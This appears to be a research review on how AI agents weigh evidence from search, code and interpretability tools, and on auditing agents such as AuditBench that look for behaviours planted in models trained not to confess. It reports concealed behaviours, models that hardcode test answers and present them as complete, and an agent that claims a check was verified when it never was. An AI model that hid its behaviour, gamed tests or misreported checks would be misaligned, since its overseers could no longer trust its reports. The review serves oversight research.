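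But even on questions whose answers never change, false search results overrode more than half of the agents' correct answers. Without search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a search. When the results gave an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted 24.5% of code results that were wrong by a factor of about 2 to 100. Stronger models did better on search but still relied on it too much. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the plausible false answers and abandoned 33% to 40% of the answers they had got right without a tool.

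On arithmetic, six models adopted 40.2% of the false results when they came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in a message. The two conditions also differed in whether the agent could use tools, so the label "tool" may not explain the whole gap.

An agent can also trust a source on a question that the source doesn't address. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes records that placed someone in locations they could not have travelled between in the time available. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that did not check whether the travel was possible, then reported that the timestamps had been verified. None of the eleven models tested challenged the impossible timeline. A deciding agent could make the same mistake with a probe for false statements by treating a low score as evidence that the target model had concealed nothing.

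Kawada and Kellis measured how much weight an agent gives its earlier opinion after receiving an outside answer. Bayes' rule gives the prior log-odds a weight of 1, but nine open models gave them only 0.20 to 0.65 in arithmetic problems. Errors that matched a mistake the model was already inclined to make did more damage than equally frequent random errors. A probe that misclassifies the same transcripts as the agent could therefore be worse than its error rates suggest.

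How reliable a source must be before it helps depends on the agent. Let G be the agent's accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy when the source offers a correct answer, and P⁻ its accuracy when the source offers a wrong one. If P⁺ is greater than P⁻, consulting the source helps only when

r > (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

Suppose a strong agent is right 80% of the time alone, 95% after a correct suggestion and 40% after a wrong one. A source improves this agent's accuracy only if it is right more than 73% of the time. For a weaker agent with figures of 50%, 90% and 20%, the threshold is 43%. A source that is right 60% of the time would therefore raise the weaker agent's accuracy from 50% to 62% and lower the stronger agent's from 80% to 73%. Kawada and Kellis likewise found in their experiments that the same evidence helped less competent models and harmed more competent ones.

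### Too little weight

The same agent can give a source too much or too little weight depending on whether it sees its own earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it which answer another model had chosen and how accurate that model was. The other model did not exist, so they could set its answers and accuracy freely.

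When the adviser disagrees, an ideal agent switches to the adviser's answer if its confidence in its own answer is below the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence at which Gemma, unable to see its earlier answer, switched half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal agent switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
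| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma often changed its answer to a two-choice question after hearing from an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Across all stated accuracies, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far.

Gemma 3 switched answers after opposing advice in 39.2% of cases when it could see its earlier answer and in 85.0% when that answer was hidden. When it could see the answer, it was on average slightly more confident in it than an ideal agent would be. An agent that writes its verdict before seeing a probe's score may likewise cling to that verdict, while one that has not yet committed may defer too readily to the score. Gemma 3 is an old model, and newer models may have different biases.

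### Outputs an agent cannot use and outputs it misreads

An agent can also misunderstand what a tool's output measures before it weighs that output. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examines an agent's use of 15 biological databases and tools through ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific software. It distinguishes output that the agent misinterprets from output that it cannot use, such as text that overflows its context window or images that a text-only agent cannot read. In one case of misinterpretation, a tool gave each region of DNA a score equal to −10 times the base-10 logarithm of a measure of statistical significance, and the agent treated this as a generic confidence score.

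The same distinction applies to interpretability tools. Most agents couldn't use a raw list of thousands of activations and would need a different format. A probe's score is easy to read, but an agent may mistake it for a probability, and a better format won't help unless it states what the number means.

Of the 91 failures that Singh and colleagues confirmed, 77 were caused by the software between the tool and the agent, which had often dropped fields or returned only part of the data. Few failures involved misinterpretation, and none involved unusable output. These proportions reflect the search method, which was mainly to compare documentation with what the software returned. Still, an agent that misuses a probe may never have received the threshold or description it needed.

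### Reading correctly and acting wrongly

Some agents adopt false content even after finding the problem with it. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models reported a false code result. The models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of these runs, and their reasoning contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Yet across search and code, only 4.2% of all the models' answers with false content included a warning to the user.

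In three of the agents, linear probes separated correct code results from corrupted ones with an AUROC of at least 0.993, but the agents still adopted 20% to 55% of the corrupted results. The probes may have responded to how odd the numbers looked, so this does not prove that the agents had recognised the errors. Kawada and Kellis offer more direct evidence. They asked models to judge a proposed answer in isolation and, in a separate trial, to solve the problem with the proposal in view. On logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had correctly rejected in isolation.

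*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) is a larger study of the gap between reading a situation correctly and acting correctly. Its "probes" are factual questions put to the model, such as whether its last action succeeded, not classifiers on activations. The study tested 17 fast models that score a list of possible actions without writing reasoning, and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1. In each of 19,663 situations, a model chose the next action and separately answered factual questions about the situation. For the six most accurate models, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every question correctly.

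Those figures overstate the failure somewhat. The questions might omit a fact that the decision requires, and in the simulated environments 5% to 42% of the actions marked wrong for a model were as good as the official answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman therefore built 1,200 situations in which a short list of rules and facts determines the right action. JEV, a commercial model, chose correctly in 79.1% of them when it had to find the facts in a record of events, and in all of them when it received the facts alone. Adding true but irrelevant facts to the record lowered its accuracy to 75.1%. Adding its own earlier answers about the relevant facts raised accuracy to 96.8%, and a program that applied the rules to those answers reached 99.6%.

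The benefit was much smaller in 2,783 of the original situations, where the questions did not cover everything the decision required. For most of the fast models, listing the questions first raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.0 points, adding the model's own answers raised it by 2.1 to 4.7, and adding correct answers raised it by 2.9 to 7.1. GPT-6.1 gained only 1.3 points from correct answers. These gains are net of some losses. In four of the stronger fast models, adding the model's own answers corrected 25% to 34% of the errors made after correct reading, but it also made 2% to 4% of the right decisions wrong, and there were about five times as many right decisions as such errors.

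An accurate summary can make an agent's decisions worse. In one group of simulated household tasks, the agent had seen one object it needed but not another. Li, Krishnan and Padman added a correct summary that included where the agent had seen the first object and which places it had not yet visited. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell from 0.659 to 0.341 because the summary made the unvisited places too prominent, and the agent went searching when it should have fetched the object it had already found. Two other models did better with the same kind of summary, so the effect depends on the agent.

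### What carries over to interpretability tools

None of these experiments gave a deciding agent a probe's score, so applying them to probes is an inference. The inference is strongest for failures that depend on how an agent combines evidence rather than on what the tool returns. The advice in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues resembles a probe's alarm, since both give one of two answers and are wrong at a known rate. We should therefore expect agents to mishandle a probe's stated accuracy in similar ways. The Gemma result also suggests that a prominent score could distract an agent from more important evidence in the transcript. Yoo's report-writing agent cited readings from the wrong passage nearly as often as genuine ones, so at least one small agent accepts worthless interpretability output.

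The adoption rates themselves are less likely to carry over to probes. An agent can copy an answer from a search result, but a probe's score only informs a judgement the agent must still make, which could reduce overreliance on the probe. However, an agent can often check a search result against its memory or redo a calculation, while it cannot recompute a score from another model's activations. Models have also had much more practice with search and code than with interpretability tools, so they could trust interpretability tools either more or less. One of the three explanations *AuditBench* gives for its tool-to-agent gap is that agents underuse the tools.

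### Prompts and reliability labels

The simplest remedy when an agent gives a source the wrong weight is an instruction. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models: to compare tool results with the agent's own knowledge and the constraints of the task, to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and to disclose conflicts to the user. The table gives the share of false content the agent adopted and, after the slash, its accuracy when the tool's results were correct.

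| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

The instruction to compare made agents more sceptical of good search results as well as bad ones. It would raise accuracy only where search was wrong on more than about 30% of questions, even if every false answer it prevented became a correct one. The instruction to verify made agents almost no more sceptical of good results. Verifying a probe's score, however, requires a different source of evidence, because rerunning the probe on the same transcript gives the same score.

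Reliability labels had less effect. When Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as having low reliability, agents adopted 70.3% of them, compared with 74.9% under a "high" label and 75.4% with no label. With numerical ratings, agents adopted 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. An agent that took the ratings into account would have adopted far fewer of the results rated 0.10. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested hints attributed to "a professor" or "my dog" inside a retrieved web page. Telling two models that the page was untrusted and that they should not rely on its answer weakened the hints from both sources, but on average all of the hints still moved the models towards the suggested answer.

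Training has not solved the problem either. Training models to prefer responses that resisted false content gave the best consistent result, but it lowered adoption of false search results by at most 4.7 points. The model with the largest drop also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when the search results were correct.

### Estimating reliability from past performance

A label or instruction can only be as good as the reliability estimate behind it. To estimate a probe's reliability, a developer can record, for each past case, the agent's verdict before it saw the probe's score, whether the probe raised an alarm, and whether the output was actually bad. Among outputs the agent cleared, the share of bad ones with an alarm divided by the share of good ones with an alarm is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. This ratio accounts for overlap between the agent's judgment and the probe's without assuming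 that the two are independent.

The record is misleading if it covers only some of the cases. Samani and Atkeson point out that a system observes outcomes only for the contributions it uses or checks. In the approve-or-hold example, suppose the agent holds any output that either it or the probe flags, and a person learns the truth only about the held ones. The person sees 980 bad outputs and 1,305 good ones, and the probe flagged 900 of each. The probe therefore appears to flag 92% of bad outputs and 69% of good ones, when the true rates are 90% and 10%. An agent given these figures would multiply the odds that an output is bad by 1.3 after an alarm, instead of by 9.

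The remedy is to check a random sample of the approved outputs too and give each sampled output more weight in the estimate. If a person checks one approved output in 20, each checked output should count as 20. This corrects the false-alarm rate well because there are thousands of good approved outputs. It is less precise for missed bad outputs because a 5% sample would contain, on average, only one of the 20 bad outputs that were approved. Samani and Atkeson also recommend checks against independent references, because two models that share training data may make the same mistakes.

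Agents that have to learn a source's reliability for themselves may not gather the evidence. In 15 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, the best first action cost slightly more but revealed how well a partner performed. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it every time, Claude Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. Sonnet did pay for explicit audits when they were worthwhile, so presenting evidence collection as a separate step may help.

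### Taking the combination away from the agent

An agent can still choose the wrong action when it has accurate probabilities. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, so the models didn't need to apply Bayes' rule. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones.

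A program can avoid this failure by doing the last steps itself, as in the experiment where code applied the rules to JEV's answers. With a probe, the agent would judge the transcript without seeing the score. The program would then use the measured rates to combine that judgement with the score, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The agent also couldn't forget to consult the probe or misread its score. The program can reserve slower or more expensive tools for cases where the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the extra time or money.

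A fixed program can't detect when a transcript is unlike any on which the developer measured the rates, whereas an agent that reads both might. It also works only for decisions with known options, such as approving or holding an output. An agent searching for an unknown behaviour has no list of options, and must decide what a tool's output suggests and what to investigate next.

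## Auditing agents that do not profit from good evidence

AuditBench measures how much different tools help an agent search for an unknown behaviour in a target model. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator agent one tool at a time and compared its success with that of an agent that could only chat with the target. They found a tool-to-agent gap, in which good evidence does not improve the agent's results. They did not test a linear probe, so for each failure we have to ask whether a probe's single score could cause it too.

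### The target models and the investigator

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every reply, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, some models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treat everyone else normally. Other models, when given an impossible programming problem, write code that contains the answers to the test cases and present it as a complete solution.

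Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. During audits, every target model had a system prompt stating that it was PRISM-4.

At this stage, many of the models admitted to the behaviour. In their March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a confession rate of about 51% for models trained on documents and 9% for models trained on conversations. They therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. The second, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it reduced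 confessions further. Each behaviour therefore appears in four models, one for each combination of training methods.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. In every condition it can write system prompts and hold conversations with the target model, and in most it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten predictions of the planted behaviour. There are 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool, and a language-model judge counts a run as a success if any of the ten predictions is right.

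The agent can make nine wrong predictions without lowering its score, so the success rate resembles a detection rate reported without a false-alarm rate. An agent that had to act on one conclusion would do worse. In the online discussion of AuditBench, a reader who had talked to the researchers said this lenient scoring was one reason chat alone succeeds so often.

In the first version of the benchmark, an average of 11.2% of the examples in the KTO training data wrongly ended with a user's message instead of the model's reply. This taught the KTO models to continue past their own replies and make up the user's response. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 investigation transcripts and found such made-up messages in about a fifth of them, nearly all from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. The success rate for chat alone was about 37%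 in the blog post, which predates the correction, and 35.5% in the rerun.

### What each tool added

The table gives success rates across all 56 models. A scaffolded tool uses another model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target model on all of them and returns the results together.

| Tool added to chat | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the target model's replies | 35.5% |
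| Scaffolded text completion | The target model's continuations of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Messages that the target model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Replies that the target model continues from a chosen opening | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | The same kinds of text, from inputs the agent writes itself | 34.5–35.0% |
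| Petri | Records of 50 conversations that another auditing agent held with the target model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A second reply to each message, with the activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

With 896 runs per tool, a difference of about one point is well within chance, so the three unscaffolded tools had no measurable effect.

Honesty steering is one of five white-box tools, which read or change the target model's internals. The others are a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The tools' effect depended a lot on how the target model had been trained. On models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. Honesty steering was 11 points worse than chat on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%.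 On models trained on conversations with the same fine-tuning, the average was about 34% with or without a white-box tool. On KTO models, white-box tools lowered the average by 3.5 points after training on documents and 3.8 points after training on conversations.

Averaged over all 56 models, the gains and losses from the five tools almost cancel out. Without honesty steering, the average gain over chat alone is about 3 points. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models.

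The success rate of scaffolded text completion also varies with how the model was trained. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. This may be because a model that learned its behaviour from raw documents reproduces similar documents when it continues raw text. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden fault would resemble, so a tool's average over the benchmark poorly predicts how useful it would be in an audit.

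### How a tool can pass a test without helping the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues used two static evaluations as proxies to refine their tools. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model the agent uses, receives all of a tool's outputs for a target model in one prompt and makes ten predictions without investigating. The judge marks these predictions in the same way as the agent's.

In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given a description of the planted behaviour and judges whether each output, read on its own, is strong evidence. An output is strong evidence if it practically reveals the behaviour or points to the right area clearly enough for an auditor to find the behaviour with follow-up questions. Outputs that are too vague, or too subtle for an auditor to notice among many others, don't count. The reported score is the share of target models for which at least 10% of the outputs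 are strong evidence.

A tool can do well on the second test and still not help an agent, because it is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to work out the behaviour from the evidence. The 10% threshold also allows a lot of noise. If a tool returns 50 outputs and five are strong evidence, it passes, whatever the other 45 contain. A false confession counts no more against the tool than a bland reply, although it may mislead an agent. A probe's AUROC is stricter about this, since it falls when negative cases receive high scores.

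Neither static evaluation subtracts what the agent could learn by chatting with the model. For example, a tool can pass either evaluation when tested on a model that flatters its users, even though any agent would notice the flattery within a few messages. The tool provides good evidence but gives the agent no new information.

The static evaluations also remove the agent's choices. They test text completion by having the target model continue the word "Dear" 50 times, whereas the investigator decides whether to use the tool and what text to start from. The evidence also differs for sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. The static evaluations use readings from one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the investigator gets readings from 50 prompts. The larger set offers more chances of a useful clue but also contains more irrelevant material.

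An agent can also do better than a model that reads the outputs once, because it can question the target model about a weak clue and confirm the behaviour.

Developers still use static evaluations on these models. *WaXup* (2026) describes a method for training models to report behaviours they have learned. The method was tested on the smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, with 50 fixed questions and a language model grading the answers. No agent took part, so the test couldn't have detected a tool-to-agent gap.

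### Tools the agent leaves unused

Sheshadri and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap, the first being that agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed some behaviours in models trained on documents, but the agent with the unscaffolded tool found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

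Agents also used tools badly. Prefilling is useful because it can make a model continue from an opening it would never have written itself, such as the start of a confession. But the investigator often supplied an opening that the target model would probably have written anyway, so the prefill revealed nothing that an ordinary message wouldn't have.

This explanation applies less to the tools most similar to a probe. The autoencoder, oracle and logit-lens tools take no input from the agent and return an analysis the experimenters prepared beforehand. The agent can fail to call them or ignore what they return, but it can't choose poor inputs. With a probe, a developer can also show the agent the score in every case.

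*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar experiment. The target models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three planted medical biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. The auditor, Gemma 4 31B, began with ten of the target model's biased answers and saw the tool's output beside each one. It could then question the target model and request more outputs from the tool. A judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

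Showing the auditor a tool's output did not always help. All three tools tested (honesty steering, autoencoder features and a variant of the logit lens) improved the score for the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered it by 0.21 for a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients. Without any tool, the auditor's performance depended largely on how often the bias appeared in the target model's written reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

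### False leads

A tool can also distract an agent from a search that would have succeeded. Petri, an automated auditor, develops written scenarios into conversations with the target model. AuditBench used Petri's 106 default scenarios, many of which give the target an opportunity for serious sabotage. The investigator could read the 50 conversations that Petri had rated most concerning or bizarre.

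Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never considered. None of the 14 planted behaviours is about self-preservation.

Petri did supply useful evidence. Some models defer to users who are wrong, which is easier to see over several turns. The agent found this behaviour in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 with Petri. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone and in only 37 with Petri. Across the two behaviours, the agent succeeded 77 times without Petri and 78 times with it, so a user who saw only the totals might conclude that Petri had no effect.

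Unlike an ideal decision-maker, the investigator can do worse with extra evidence, because tokens it spends on a false lead are no longer available for better ideas. A probe's score takes no time to read, but a false alarm may still lead the investigator to spend the rest of its investigation looking for deception that isn't there.

Honesty steering produced false leads more directly. The steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent then investigated the differences between its two replies. The agent couldn't avoid the steered replies, because the steering tool replaced the ordinary chat tool and returned one for every message.

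The second kind of steering worked the same way but shifted the activations in a different direction, which Sheshadri and colleagues computed by comparing replies that open with a confession to replies that open with a neutral phrase. This steering was among the best white-box tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The agent and the form of the output were the same for both kinds of steering, so the content of the steered replies must be a major reason honesty steering failed.

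### From a clue to a hypothesis

In other cases, the agent reads a relevant clue but doesn't work out what it means. For the models that hardcode answers to test cases, the sparse autoencoder returned features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This was the right area, but agents followed up with general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving the model an impossible problem and checking whether it cheated. Petri's summaries of another group of models described their enthusiasm growing over the conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

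Autoencoder features did lead the investigator agent to a different behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On a model trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent asked the model about AI policy and found that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

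The two cases probably ended differently because of what the agent had to do after reading the features. In one case, the obvious next step was to ask about AI regulation, and the model's answer to such a question reveals the bias. In the other, a question about programming reveals nothing unless the problem is impossible, and no feature suggested trying an impossible problem. A test of whether the features pointed to the right area would have scored the tool about the same in both cases.

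The success is weaker evidence for autoencoders than it appears. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, and the average benefit across the benchmark was small. The model was also one of 12 on which they had tuned their tools, including the filter that removes incoherent autoencoder features. Other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

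For some behaviours, no white-box tool helped. When a model praised only researchers from Anthropic, the investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with it. With scaffolded user sampling, the target model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

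A probe can't help an agent find a behaviour that nobody thought to train a probe for, and most of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench are too specific for anyone to have trained one in advance.

### Is the agent or the tool at fault?

The gains from scaffolding suggest that the tools provide good evidence and that the agent needs more support to use it. With scaffolding, text completion went from making no difference to being the best tool in the benchmark, even though the investigator and target models were the same. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the scaffold matters as much as the underlying technique, though they expect the scaffold to matter less as agents improve.

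Scaffolding also changes how much evidence the agent receives. One call can return 100 continuations, and the 25,000-token limit doesn't count tool outputs. An agent that wrote each input itself would run out of tokens long before it gathered as much. The rise to 58.0% therefore reflects both better inputs and many more of them, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

An earlier result from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) also suggests that single agents leave evidence unused. An investigator agent played an auditing game in which the target model secretly exploits the biases of reward models. The agent could chat with the target, use interpretability tools and search the training data, but it won only 13% of the time. It tended to settle on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their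 findings. This raised the success rate to 42% with the same tools and target model.

Part of this rise must come from having more attempts. If each agent has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time. The outer agent would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, but that is a different skill from using a tool well. The researchers also developed the agent on this same game, so it may do better here than it would elsewhere.

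Interpretability did help in this game, and Anthropic describes it and the search over training data as key to winning. In one run, the agent suspected, after using an interpretability tool, that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing the model. The same tool may be more productive in this game than in AuditBench because a model with 52 fictional biases gives an investigator many possible clues, whereas each AuditBench model has only one planted behaviour.

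Agents also do worse in investigations than in static tests when no interpretability tool is involved. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that ten combinations of a model and its supporting software were good at judging whether a proposed action was justified, but did worse when they had to investigate and act themselves. Many failures came from stopping the investigation too early. Some of the gap in AuditBench therefore probably comes from a general weakness of agents that better interpretability tools won't remove.

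On the forum LessWrong, one reader drew a less favourable conclusion about the tools, calling the AuditBench results "a meaningful negative update" on using interpretability for audits. The target models had learned not to confess in conversation, which should have given white-box tools, which read a model's internals, an advantage over questioning. Yet they mostly did no better. Another reader agreed about today's methods but thought that much better ones might exist, because researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

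The training may not have favoured white-box tools as much as the first reader supposed. Both kinds of steering still depend on what the target model writes, so training a model not to confess could weaken them too. That doesn't explain why the sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little, since they read activations directly. The agent also had help using these tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw outputs too long and noisy for an agent, so they filtered the autoencoder and oracle outputs in several stages.

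A tool can also help the same investigator a lot by returning a hypothesis in words. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour when asked. When the adapter is added to a new model built on the same base, the model often correctly describes a behaviour that the adapter was not trained on.

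With this tool, AuditBench's standard agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These results come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so the 59% isn't comparable with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion in the rerun. But they show that Claude Haiku 4.5 can use information from inside a model if the tool has already turned it into a statement to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise presents written descriptions as an improvement on earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders, whose outputs are complex and not self-explanatory.

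Even with the adapter, some evidence went unused. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models (89%). A model counts toward that figure even if only one of many descriptions was correct, and an agent has to work out which description to believe.

The answer to the dispute seems to depend on the tool. The agent's failure to call the text-completion tool is well documented, and a scaffold largely fixed it for models trained on documents. Honesty steering produced misleading outputs. The evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed, since their features gave the agent a useful lead in one case and a lead it couldn't follow in another. In Pando, the autoencoder outputs contained almost nothing about the planted rule, so no agent could have benefited from them.

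A user choosing a tool today can ignore the dispute, because the measured uplift is what they will get from that tool with that agent. It matters to developers, who have to decide whether to improve the tool's output, the scaffold or the agent, and to anyone who expects the next generation of agents to solve the problem.

### What stronger agents can do with autoencoder features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents built on much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent received the names of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms. For each concept, it had to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The agent could write its own test sentences and see which features they activated. Tan and colleagues compared its choices with features that human experts had selected.

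One score measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from similar and unrelated texts. It is calculated as 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), with negative values set to zero. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.91 and the experts' features scored 98.92, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.965 and 0.995. Another score measures how strongly the output expresses the concept when the feature is added to the model's activations. Here the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features 57.75. A feature can therefore detect a concept well without strongly affecting what the model writes.

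The agents could design good tests. When looking for a feature that represents cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that activated at 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "copycat killer", which gave 44.00, and "catalytic converter", which gave 24.54. It concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

The agents also misread their own results. Opus 5 was looking for a Portuguese feature and tested the same sentence in three languages, but it submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a clinical symptoms feature and chose one with an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. It called that activation negligible in its report. Claude Sonnet 5 often had the experts' feature in its first list of candidates but didn't test it. These errors resemble those of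 the AuditBench investigator, though the agents are stronger and the task is narrower.

More searching did not reliably help. Opus 5 tested 80 features per concept on average and Kimi K3 only 32, but their overall scores were almost the same (65.41 and 65.82). The experts' features scored 85.56. The overall score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model capability, across the models that appear in both rankings, so agents will probably get better at this task as models improve.

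That wouldn't close the whole tool-to-agent gap, because every agent in SAEScientist-Bench knew which concept to look for. An auditor starts from a list of features and first has to guess which one matters and what behaviour it points to. In AuditBench, the agents that saw features about programming formats failed at this step.

Better agents may also reach a limit set by the features. In *Automating interpretability with agents* (Parkhamchuk and Payne), an agent that could run experiments wrote explanations of autoencoder features. Its explanations scored 82%, compared with 84% for an existing automated method that runs no such experiments. Human experts with tools for testing prompts and steering scored 58%. Parkhamchuk and Payne take these results as weak evidence that the features or the scoring method limit the scores. The low human score makes the scoring method a plausible cause, since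 it may reward the style of automated explanations more than their accuracy.

Outside such tests, stronger agents have not clearly benefited from activation tools, as *Would this change your answer?* found for ordinary model behaviour.

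## Whether usefulness on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones

Auditing games measure uplift on planted behaviours, but users mostly worry about natural ones. A tool and agent that do well on planted behaviours can do badly on natural ones, because the training that plants a behaviour also changes the model in other ways, some of which make the behaviour easier to find. Measured uplift therefore depends on the cases tested as well as on the tool and the agent.

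### Traces left by narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that training a behaviour into a model can leave clear traces of that behaviour in its activations. They studied 33 finetuned models, including some trained to believe false facts and some trained to keep a word secret. They ran each model and the model it was finetuned from on 10,000 pieces of web text, then averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

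The differences reflected the planted behaviour even though the web text was unrelated to it. When Minder and colleagues translated the differences into words, those from a model with false beliefs about baking cakes gave words such as "culinary". Adding the difference to a model's activations made it write text much like its training data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

An agent built on GPT-5 received these readings and could send five prompts to the models. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. An agent without the readings that could send 50 prompts did so for 39%, and an agent with the readings but no prompts did so for 82%.

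Minder and colleagues think overfitting causes these traces. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its training error by representing cakes whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of three models' activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. All three then predicted their training data worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. Training for general chat, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. An agent that finds planted behaviours by reading such traces may therefore find no trace when a behaviour arises in ordinary training.

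Traces could also make a probe seem more useful than it is. A trace that is always present in a model's activations can't help a probe tell that model's lies from its honest answers, but it could help when the lies come from a model with a planted goal and the honest answers from a model without one. The clearest evidence so far that a probe adds information comes from a comparison of this kind by Hollinsworth and colleagues, so we can't rule out that traces contributed.

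### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

The obvious remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones was enough to weaken the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents usually could identify no more than the general subject. Some models also learned the false facts less well.

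The remedy looks less dependable in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour. The researchers built 61 of them from two small models, using three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, a control that AuditBench lacks. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

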